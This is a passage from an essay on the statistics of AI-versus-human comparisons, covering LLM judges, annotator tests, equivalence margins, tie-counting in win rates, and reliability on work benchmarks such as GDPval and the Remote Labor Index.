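This second error still occurs. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) correlated an LLM judge's scores with the mean of 16 experts' ratings, and also correlated the ratings of each pair of experts. The judge's correlation was substantially higher, and the paper takes this to mean that the judge tracks expert opinion more consistently than the experts track each other. But averaging 16 ratings removes most of their individual noise, so a typical 17th expert's ratings would probably also have correlated better with the mean than with any one colleague's.

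*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) measured how much the choice of human comparison matters. Five models and three people rated the quality of answers to questions about culture. The models seemed to beat the human level of agreement when the researchers scored them against the mean of all three people. In a matched comparison, the correlation between a model and one person was 0.418, while the correlation between two people was 0.474. The models therefore reached 88% of the human level on answer quality, and only 58% and 66% on two more subjective ratings.

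Even a matched comparison can be too small to support a firm conclusion. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on which of two AI-written research reports was better 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The test used ten pairs of reports and 50 human judgements, and the 95% confidence interval for the 68% is 54% to 80%. If the experts' errors were independent, 58% agreement would mean each expert was right about 70% of the time, and GPT-5.5's accuracy could then be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

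### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a procedure that makes the comparison fair and gives a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out. (For numeric ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings.)
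2. Count the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests.
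5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

In symbols, the model wins against annotator j if the data support

$$\rho_j^{\text{model}} > \rho_j^{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

where each ρ is a share from the second step. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

Suppose that on 100 items the model matches the other judges better on 15, the person does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the model does at least as well on a 0.80 share of the items and the person on 0.85. The model wins with the allowance of 0.2 used for experts (p is about 0.007), but not with the 0.1 used for crowd workers (p is about 0.2). The same results could therefore pass against experts and fail against crowd workers. The larger allowance makes sense for a researcher with a budget, since experts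 cost more, but it lets a model pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Almost all the models passed on four of the datasets, including two sets of restaurant reviews. None passed on the expert labels from MT-Bench, the question set used for the first claim that GPT-4 matched people. That dataset had only three annotators and about 82 items for each, so the small sample may have contributed to the failure.

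A model can also pass the test by favoring the judges' most common answer. When experts rated whether summaries were consistent with their sources, they gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small model whose ratings of the summaries correlated at only 0.12 with the experts', passed the test for consistency because it gave high scores about as often as they did. Stronger models gave the top score about 30% of the time and failed.

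Calderon and colleagues also proved that a judge scores highest on their measure by always giving the annotators' majority answer (or their mean, for numeric ratings), so a judge that correctly disagrees with the majority scores lower. They warn that a researcher could choose weak annotators to help a model pass, and ask that studies report how well the annotators agreed.

### A newer version of the test

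*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the same people label every item, which crowdsourced data seldom meet. The method draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls. A model passes if the data show that it raises disagreement by less than 10%, where disagreement is 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha. For instance, if alpha is 0.6, the replacement must lower it by less than 0.04.

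The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 datasets. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. People agreed very closely on that dataset (an alpha of 0.90), and the best model's label cut agreement to 0.61.

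One of the datasets, a collection of small photographs, has known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picks out accurate models. People were right 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is encouraging for tasks that people mostly get right.

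Passing the test means little when human judges hardly agree with each other. If a random label replaces one of three human labels, only one of the three pairs of labels still carries information, so alpha falls to about a third of its value. An alpha of 0.6 would fall by 0.4, which is ten times the limit. But an alpha of 0.09 would fall by only 0.06, which is within the limit of 0.091. In simulations, random labels started to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

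### LLM judges against specialists

The largest recent comparison with experts comes from medicine. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare answers to 620 real clinical questions in their own specialties. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialized clinical tool. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs of answers.

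The models' rankings generally matched the physicians' in putting OpenEvidence first, but not in the order of the others. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse, the average correlation with the physicians was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Combining the three judges gave −0.07, lower than Gemini or Claude alone.

These correlations are rough. Four systems form only six pairs, so swapping two adjacent systems in a ranking lowers a correlation by a third of a point, and the physicians rated Gemini and Claude almost equally for accuracy. GPT-5.5's error was more serious, because it strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last on all five qualities they scored. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons tends to cancel out random disagreements but doesn't remove a bias towards one system.

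The physicians weren't very consistent either. Two physicians who judged the same pair of answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time, with kappas of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the qualities and only 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. A judge could match that level of agreement on single comparisons and still produce a different ranking. OpenEvidence sent out the surveys, and about half the physicians had accounts with it, though it also led among those without accounts.

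LLM judges do better with narrower questions. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), they scored models' attempts to discover scientific laws on three points, such as whether the model had merely recalled a known law. The judges' kappas with the combined labels of five experts were 0.77 to 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts. This comparison is also mismatched, because it sets agreement with combined labels against agreement between individuals, and on validity the judge's 0.82 only equalled the lowest kappa for any two experts. But the judges' kappas with individual experts were 0.66 to 0.88, so they agreed with experts at least nearly as well as experts agreed with each other.

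*What Users Cannot See* (2026) avoids overstating a similar result. When rating one quality of emotional support, two clinically trained experts had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other, while two LLM judges had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average. The paper explains that averaging raises agreement, so the figures don't show that the models outperformed the experts. Comparing the models with lay raters is fairer because both were measured against the experts' average, and the models' scores were closer to it.

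### When people share the same mistakes

The arithmetic so far assumed that annotators' errors are independent. Suppose instead that 20% of questions are misleading, and that each annotator gets only 20% of those right but 95% of the rest. Overall accuracy is still 80%. Two annotators now agree 86% of the time, because they often make the same mistake. A perfect judge agrees with each of them only 80% of the time, so it falls below the human level. A model that always gives the most popular answer is wrong on every misleading question, yet it agrees with each annotator 92% of the time.

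To find out whether this happens in practice, researchers need an answer key that doesn't come from people's opinions. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) used the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page at random and records which version gets more of them to buy or sign up. Fifteen practitioners, each with at least two years' experience running such tests, looked at screenshots from 50 past tests and predicted the winners.

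The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, about the same as chance. Answers they felt confident about were no better, at 49.3%, and a majority vote of all fifteen picked 24 of the 50 winners. But they agreed with each other far more than chance would explain, with an average kappa of 0.53. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed about half the time, for a kappa of about zero.

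Voting didn't help because the fifteen people's answers were correlated at 0.54. By the same pooling formula as for forecasters, they carry about as much information as 1.8 independent people, and even independent opinions are useless if each is no better than a guess.

AI judges behaved similarly on a larger set of tests. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.74 with each other but only about 0.2 with the real results. Dooskin attributes this to people and models having absorbed the same folk wisdom about web design. A model that copied the practitioners' majority vote would have been the ideal judge in the alternative annotator test but would have picked fewer than half of the winners.

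The choice of tests may have lowered the practitioners' score. The new version wins most published A/B tests, partly because companies build versions they expect to win, but Dooskin chose 25 tests that the old version had won and 25 that the new one had. This prevents people from scoring well by always picking the newer-looking page, but it also overrepresents cases in which professional expectations had failed. With 50 tests, the study could have missed a modest amount of skill, since the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from −0.24 to 0.17. Dooskin's company also sells an AI tool for this task, so it benefits if human experts look weak. These caveats do less to explain why the practitioners agreed so strongly with one another when they were so often wrong.

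### Disagreement within the labels

Even without a shared mistake, most people can reject the official answer, as they did on about a quarter of the benchmark items that Ying and colleagues tested. One item asked whether the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was supportive. The official answer was "unsupportive", but most participants, who saw the remark without context, leaned toward "supportive".

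Participants answered with a slider from 1 to 100, and 58% of their ratings fell between 20 and 80, so most ratings were less definite than the yes or no in the answer key. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers, rather than with a single label.

A model can score higher on agreement when its answers don't reflect how much people disagree. If 60% of people call a joke offensive, two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always calls the joke offensive agrees with 60% of people, while one whose answers varied as people's do would average only 52%. The usual test compares a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, so it would rate the first model as better than human even though that model never gives the minority's answer.

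The minority may also be a particular demographic group. Omar and colleagues studied how annotators from 13 overlapping demographic groups rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed the test when the groups were combined, but only one, Gemma-3-12B, passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. For studies where differences of opinion matter, Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately, or failing a model if its labels vary much less than people's.

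### Taste, policy and outcomes

Agreement with human judges is the right target when a study is trying to measure people's judgement. If a company wants to know which of two replies its customers prefer, the customers' judgement is the correct answer. But the model has to agree with those customers in particular, because graduate students or crowd workers may have different preferences.

Agreement with human judges is also the right target when the task is to apply a policy or a definition. Whether a post breaks a platform's rules depends on how the platform interprets them, so the answer key should come from the staff with the authority to interpret them. The same applies to Gilardi and colleagues' study, where the researchers wrote the category definitions and trained the students to apply them, so a crowd worker who read a definition differently was wrong for the purposes of that study.

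When a judgement predicts something observable, it should be scored against the outcome, as forecasts are. Designers' opinions don't determine which page wins an A/B test, and reviewers' approval doesn't determine whether a program runs. In these cases, agreement with experts is at best a substitute, useful when outcomes are slow or expensive to collect.

Many tasks have some parts that experts can judge and others that must be checked against outcomes. Physicians can say whether an answer is useful to them, but clinical trials are needed to show whether the treatment it recommends works. A study can score these parts separately, using physicians' judgments for usefulness and trial evidence for accuracy. When outcomes are available for only some cases, researchers can check both the experts and the model against those outcomes before relying on either for the rest. A company that has already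 run 50 A/B tests can do this with almost no extra work.

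## When "no significant difference" is called parity

The tests that decide whether a model can replace a human annotator set a limit in advance on how much worse the model may be. Many other comparisons of AI with people set no such limit. Researchers look for a statistically significant difference, find none and report parity, as Microsoft's 2018 definition allowed. But *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that there is one and the study was too small or too noisy to detect it.

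Researchers often mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of no difference. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten psychology journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as a sign that the effect didn't exist.

### Ten headache specialists and three models

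In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) had ten specialists each write a 200- to 300-word summary of the research on one clinical question, such as how to treat cluster headache. Three models, Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, wrote summaries for the same ten questions using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. Each specialist then judged all four summaries for five questions that other specialists had answered, without knowing who or what had written them. This produced 50 evaluations, each with scores from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness, conciseness and usefulness.

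The specialists' summaries averaged 8.14 for usefulness, and those of Sonnet, the best model, averaged 7.34. The difference had a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Sonnet also didn't differ significantly from the specialists on the other three qualities, and Lozano and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to theirs. If the lack of a significant difference counts as parity, Llama 3.1 reached parity on correctness (8.56 against 9.14, p = 0.059), although it had the lowest usefulness score of the three models.

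The raters' first choices suggest a clearer difference. They chose the specialist's summary in 26 of the 50 evaluations, while 12 or 13 would be expected if all four sources were equally good. The other 24 first choices went to models, so a reporter could also write that the raters preferred an AI summary nearly half the time, but there were three AI summaries for each human one.

### How large the difference could be

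A confidence interval is more informative here than the p-value. The usefulness scores had variances of 3.96 for the specialists and 4.64 for Sonnet, with 50 scores each, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3.96}{50} + \frac{4.64}{50}} \approx 0.415$$

The 95% interval extends about 1.98 standard errors either side of the observed difference of 0.80 points, from −0.02 to 1.62. The data are therefore as compatible with a specialist lead of 1.6 points as with no difference. A 1.6-point lead would be slightly larger than the specialists' observed lead over GPT-4o (1.54 points), which is too large to call parity.

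Whether the difference counts as significant also depends on which test the researchers choose. The p-value of 0.057 comes from a two-tailed test, which checks for a difference in either direction. A one-tailed test of whether the specialists were better gives a p-value of 0.03, so if Lozano and colleagues had planned that test in advance, they would have reported that the specialists did significantly better.

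Even this interval treats the 50 evaluations as independent, which they weren't. Ten people rated only ten summaries from each source, with five raters per summary. If one specialist wrote an unusually good summary, all five of its scores would tend to be high. By the pooling formula used for forecasters, a correlation of 0.25 between the five ratings of each summary would double the variance of the mean and widen the interval to about −0.4 to 2.0. But the same raters scored both sources, so comparing each rater's scores for the same question would remove differences in harshness and might narrow the interval. The published averages aren't enough to show which effect is larger.

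The blinding was also imperfect, because the raters identified the specialist's summary 64% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Some may have favoured a colleague's work once they recognized it. Since Lozano and colleagues generated the AI summaries in early 2025, the study can't show how specialists compare with current models.

### Why small studies find parity

Suppose the specialists' true lead is 0.8 points and scores vary as much as they did in this study. With 10 independent ratings of each source, researchers would fail to find a significant difference about 87% of the time. With 50 ratings they would miss it 52% of the time, with 100 ratings 23%, and with 200 ratings 3%. A team that wants to announce parity therefore has an incentive to run a small study. Noisier ratings also make the difference harder to detect, since doubling their standard deviation has the same effect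 as discarding three-quarters of them.

In very small studies, a significant result can be impossible. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (Lindskog, Öttl and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with a panel of three physiotherapists. The models and the panel each summarized guidance on rehabilitation after knee injuries, then answered questions about it, some of them misleading. Three other physiotherapists rated the results. On the misleading questions about the first part of the guidance, all three raters gave Claude and Gemini a typical score of 2, the maximum, and the human panel a 1.

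All three raters agreed completely that the models did better, yet the p-value for each model against the panel was 0.083, the lowest this version of the test can produce with three raters. An exact version can't go below 0.25, so no ratings could have produced a significant difference with either version. In this case, "no significant difference" hid a possible AI lead rather than a human one. Lindskog and colleagues warn that their non-significant results aren't evidence of equivalence, but more people will read the paper's title than its limitations.

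In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in a project that repeated published cancer experiments. The project counted an original finding of no effect as replicated if the second result was also non-significant, and 11 of 15 passed. Pawel and colleagues then tested whether both results ruled out an effect larger than 0.74 standard deviations, a generous limit. Only 4 of the 15 pairs did. For 11 to pass, effects of more than two standard deviations would have to count as negligible.

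More ratings of the same few texts don't solve the problem. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019), which re-examined Microsoft's claim, recommends using the number of distinct translations as the sample size, rather than the number of ratings. By that count, the headache study has a sample of ten. The paper also recommends a power analysis before a study begins.

### Equivalence testing

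To support a claim of parity, researchers have to show that any difference is too small to matter. They first choose an equivalence margin, Δ, the largest difference that will still count as "as good as". The usual method, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out for psychologists, then uses two one-sided tests. One tries to reject the possibility that people are better by Δ or more, and the other the possibility that the AI is better by Δ or more. If d is the human lead and SE its standard error, the two test statistics are

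$$\frac{\Delta - d}{SE} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\Delta + d}{SE}$$

With 50 ratings per source, both test statistics must be above about 1.66 to show equivalence. For usefulness in the headache study, with a margin of one point, they are 0.48 and 4.34. The data rule out Sonnet being a full point better than the specialists, but not a full point worse.

Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same answer as the two tests. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error. Drug regulators use this rule for generic medicines. Tomek and colleagues explain that two drugs count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio between them, usually of the amounts absorbed, lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

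The last column below gives the smallest margin at which each comparison would pass. All the figures treat the ratings as independent, so the true intervals may be wider.

| Quality | Specialists' lead over Sonnet | p-value | 90% interval | Smallest margin that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 0.00 | 1.0 | −0.40 to 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 0.02 | 0.95 | −0.47 to 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Completeness | 0.46 | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.96 | 0.96 |
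| Usefulness | 0.80 | 0.057 | 0.11 to 1.49 | 1.49 |

None of the four rows shows a significant difference, but they support parity to very different degrees. With a margin of one point, Sonnet would be equivalent to the specialists on conciseness, correctness and, barely, completeness, but not on usefulness. With a margin of half a point, it would be equivalent only on conciseness.

Lakens notes that using both kinds of test has four possible outcomes. With a one-point margin, Sonnet's correctness is equivalent and not significantly different, while its usefulness is undetermined, because the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. GPT-4o's usefulness is significantly different and not equivalent. A large study can also find a difference that is statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent. Chance can't explain the 54% preference for AI passages in the *New York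 Times* quiz, but it would still count as a match if the margin had been set at five percentage points either side of 50%.

### As good as, or at least as good as

An AI system that is clearly better than people fails an equivalence test, because being better is also a difference. Someone deciding whether to use the system usually needs to know only that it isn't meaningfully worse. This is called non-inferiority, and showing it requires only one of the two tests, the one used to reject a human lead of Δ or more.

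Omar and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for LLM judges. In their simulations, models better than the human annotators passed the non-inferiority version of the test 98% of the time. When they switched to an equivalence rule and changed nothing else, the pass rate fell to 3%. Equivalence is the right standard when a model has to behave like people, such as when it stands in for survey respondents. For summaries or translations, non-inferiority is normally enough.

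Neither test can support a claim of parity unless someone also states how much less accurate the AI system could be and still count as level. This applies to results like the one on ForecastBench, where a p-value of 0.41 was taken to mean that an AI system was level with superforecasters.

### How many ratings a parity claim needs

Lakens gives a formula for the number of ratings that an equivalence test needs from each source. If σ² is the variance of the ratings, it is

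$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_\alpha + z_{\beta/2})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where the two z values depend on the risks of error that the researchers accept. For a 5% chance of wrongly declaring equivalence and an 80% chance of detecting it when the sources are truly equal, they are 1.645 and 1.282.

In the headache study, the variance of the usefulness ratings was about 4.3. A margin of half a point would therefore require

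$$n = \frac{2 \times 4.3 \times (1.645 + 1.282)^2}{0.5^2} \approx 295$$

ratings of each source, about six times as many as the study had. A non-inferiority test with the same margin would need about 213. If five people rated each summary and their ratings correlated at 0.25, the equivalence test would need twice as many ratings, or 590 per source, spread over 118 questions.

Collecting 295 ratings for each of two sources would take the specialists more than 350 hours, since they spent more than 120 hours on 200 ratings. Doubling the margin to one point would cut the required sample to a quarter, or 74 ratings per source. Researchers with small budgets will therefore be tempted to choose wide margins, but readers can at least see a wide margin and object to it.

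### Where the ties go

A decision rule must also specify what happens when a rater has no preference. The best-known case is *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden et al., 2023), which *Nature Medicine* published in 2024. Ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries of 100 radiology reports, 100 patient questions and 100 sets of hospital progress notes with summaries by medical experts. Five physicians judged each pair without knowing which summary was which. They said which was more complete, which had less false information and which had less unimportant information, and could answer that the two were equal.

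Overall, they preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of comparisons and the expert's in 19%, and judged the two equal in the other 45%. The abstract combines the 36% and the 45% to report that the model's summaries were equivalent or superior in a majority of cases. At least five different headlines could be written from the same results.

| Headline | Treatment of ties | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| AI equals or beats experts 81% of the time | Count for the AI | 36 + 45 |
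| Experts equal or beat AI 64% of the time | Count for the experts | 19 + 45 |
| Physicians prefer AI summaries only 36% of the time | Count against the AI | 36 |
| AI wins 65% of decided comparisons | Left out | 36 / (36 + 19) |
| AI has a win rate of 58.5% | Split equally | 36 + 45 / 2 |

The first two headlines can both be true because ties count for both sides. If w, t and l are the shares of AI wins, ties and losses, the two "equal or better" rates add up to 1 + t, and both are above 50% whenever the gap between w and l is smaller than t. If an AI system wins 20% of comparisons, ties 45% and loses 35%, it equals or beats people 65% of the time despite losing far more often than it wins. That rate would rise to about 76% if 30% of the judgements were automatic ties from raters who hadn't read the texts. Win-or-tie rates, which are also common in tests of AI on professional work, therefore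 mean little without the share of losses.

When other people retell the results, they tend to leave out the ties. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported that physicians preferred the AI summaries "more often than not", which is true only if the ties are excluded. A later review, *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*, states that the physicians preferred AI summaries of four kinds of text, including doctor-patient conversations. The physicians never judged the conversations, because Van Veen and colleagues thought they were too long for the study.

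Van Veen and colleagues also call the tied summaries "non-inferior". In an earlier version of the paper, *Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), they wrote that the study "affirms the non-inferiority of machine-generated summaries". But they never set a margin, and a physician judging two summaries equal isn't a non-inferiority test.

Their evidence is nevertheless much stronger than a non-significant result. GPT-4 scored significantly higher than the experts on all three questions, and a system that is better on average is also non-inferior. Its win rate was 17 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Even if we count only the 300 distinct source texts as the sample, rather than all the physicians' judgements, the 95% interval for that lead is about 9 to 25 points. The exceptions were in individual tasks, where GPT-4 made significantly fewer errors on only two of the three kinds of text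 and its summaries of radiology reports were not more concise.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond these records, because the progress notes all came from intensive care at one medical centre. Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of this kind in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*. They question the claim that models outperform medical experts, citing Van Veen and colleagues' experimental design and evaluation method. Only two of the 30 studies tested a model on data from outside the collection used to develop it.

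### Are margins arbitrary?

Researchers who avoid equivalence tests can reply that nobody knows the right margin, so any claim that depends on one is arbitrary. Tomek and colleagues accept that researchers will choose different margins but say that this "is not a flaw", because a stated margin lets readers see the judgement and dispute it.

A study that doesn't state a margin still uses one implicitly. In the headache study, a difference in usefulness had to reach about 0.82 points to be significant, so treating "no significant difference" as parity meant counting any smaller observed gap as a match. The cutoff would have been about 1.9 points with 10 ratings per source and 0.18 with 1,000. The implicit margin therefore depends on the size of the study instead of on what matters to patients or doctors, and it is widest in the smallest studies.

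Sometimes the scale itself suggests a sensible margin. For correctness, the raters in the headache study took off one point for each flaw, such as an invented citation or a misreading of a study. A margin of half a point would allow one extra flaw in every two summaries. A doctor can judge whether that is tolerable without knowing statistics, and might accept it in background reading but not in advice about doses.

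Other margins come from convention or budget. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), which tested AI-written exam questions, used a margin of 0.2 standard deviations because 0.1 would have required an impractically large sample and 0.3 might have been too lenient. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better way to choose a margin use the smallest effect their study can reliably detect. This is workable for basic psychology but a poor basis for claiming human parity, because it again gives the smallest studies the widest margins.

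Researchers can also show how much their conclusion depends on the margin. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested whether eight models reproduced a difference between homeowners' and renters' views on affordable housing. Only Qwen 2.5 passed at the margin fixed in advance, 0.20 points of support. It also passed at 0.15 but not at 0.10, and Phi-4 passed at 0.25. The other six models failed at every margin.

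A paper can also report the smallest margin that the data support and let readers compare it with their own. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for a test of whether models can report on their own computation, and the last column of the headache table does the same. But a developer who wants to claim parity still has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, anyone who knew that Sonnet's usefulness score would pass at 1.49 points could set the margin at 1.5 and claim that it had matched the specialists.

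## Why average quality does not show reliability

Equivalence tests, like most of the other comparisons, use average scores. A model can match the experts' average score within a strict margin and still produce an unusable output every week. Reliability is how consistently a system avoids unacceptable failures across cases, and researchers have to measure it separately.

### Equal means, unequal failures

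Suppose a person writes reports that always score 7 out of 10, while a system writes reports that score 7.3 in 95% of cases and 1.3 in the other 5%. The system's mean score is also 7 (0.95 × 7.3 + 0.05 × 1.3), and it wins 95% of paired comparisons. But if reports scoring below 5 are unusable, one in twenty of the system's reports is unusable, compared with none of the person's.

Neither the mean nor the win rate shows how much the scores vary, how bad the worst reports are, whether a reader would notice the bad ones, or whether the same fault recurs.

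A small study could easily miss the problem. If researchers sampled ten of the system's reports, there would be a 60% chance that none was bad, and the system would look both better than the person and just as steady. After n outputs without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with the data (at 95% confidence) is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Each model in the headache study wrote ten outputs. If a model produces ten outputs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time, researchers need about 300 outputs in a row without a failure. A sample large enough to estimate average quality reasonably well can be far too small to rule out rare, serious failures.

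### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, compares AI systems with professionals on the kind of work those professionals do. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. People in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, basing them on real work products. Each task is a request, usually with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file.

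Human graders judged a subset of 220 tasks, each of which took a professional nearly seven hours on average. Every model attempted each task three times, and three professionals from the relevant occupation compared each attempt with a human expert's work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The graders weren't told which work came from a model, although its style could reveal it, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two graders agreed 71% of the time.

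The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. The rate then rose quickly. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and in April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates all count ties as successes for the AI. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead uses Elo scores from a related test, GDPval-AA v2. Elo scores rank competitors against one another, so on their own they don't show how often a model matches an expert.

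Patwardhan and colleagues also took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the expert's and had other professionals rate how serious the failure was. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad", meaning unfit for use, or "catastrophic". The "catastrophic" rating, given about 3% of the time, was for harmful or dangerously wrong work, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new rater disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work.

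GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. If it lost that many and 3% of the losses were catastrophic, then about 1.8% of all its deliverables were catastrophic, or one in 55. A firm that used 100 deliverables unchecked would have had an 84% chance of at least one catastrophe, assuming that failures were independent. If the same share of GPT-5.5's losses were catastrophic, its higher score would imply a catastrophe in about one deliverable in 220. But that share could have risen or fallen, and a win-or-tie rate doesn't measure it.

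The severity ratings cover only the comparisons that GPT-5 lost, but a deliverable that beat a poor human one could also have been unfit for use. The professionals didn't rate the human deliverables for severity either, so the number of those that would have been catastrophic is unknown.

### The Remote Labor Index

The same models look much less capable on a second benchmark, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 completed projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio production and game development. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours.

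An AI agent gets the brief and the input files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The project counts as automated if most of them find that the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, did this on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables they analysed, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

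Scores have since risen sharply. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

Some of the early progress came from a better setup. For the Fable 5 results, agents had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized their drafts until it accepted them or the budget ran out.

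Three OpenAI models have scores on both benchmarks.

| Model | GDPval, equal to or better than the expert | Remote Labor Index, acceptable projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

(GPT-5's first figure is what the paper calls its win rate, which may leave out ties.)

The gap between the two columns doesn't appear to come from freelance projects being longer and leaving more time for something to go wrong. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Agents took minutes to finish some work that takes a person hours, such as digital art, but failed at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

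The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval's tasks mostly involve documents and come with full instructions. GPT-5 did worse when researchers cut the prompts by more than half and left it to work out the missing context. The freelance projects often require an agent to operate 3D, video or audio software and check the result by eye or ear.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also use different decision rules. GDPval's graders chose the better of two products, so a report with one weak page could still win. On the Remote Labor Index, a project can fail because of one missing scene or one file that won't open.

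The choice of tasks can lower a score even when all the work is valuable. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) picked fields where they expect AI to be most profitable, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They made the test hard enough that the best model scored 12% when the test launched in November 2026.

### Succeeding every time

Both benchmarks average over many tasks, so neither shows whether a model that completes a task today would complete it again tomorrow. Succeeding repeatedly is much harder than succeeding once. If a job has twenty steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, its chance of getting all twenty right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, assuming that failures are independent and nothing corrects them. To finish the whole job 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time. A check that caught and fixed half the errors would raise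 the chance of finishing correctly from 36% to 60%.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts at a single task. The measure pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that a system succeeds on all k of k attempts, averaged over the tasks in a test. If the system succeeds at task i with probability p on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

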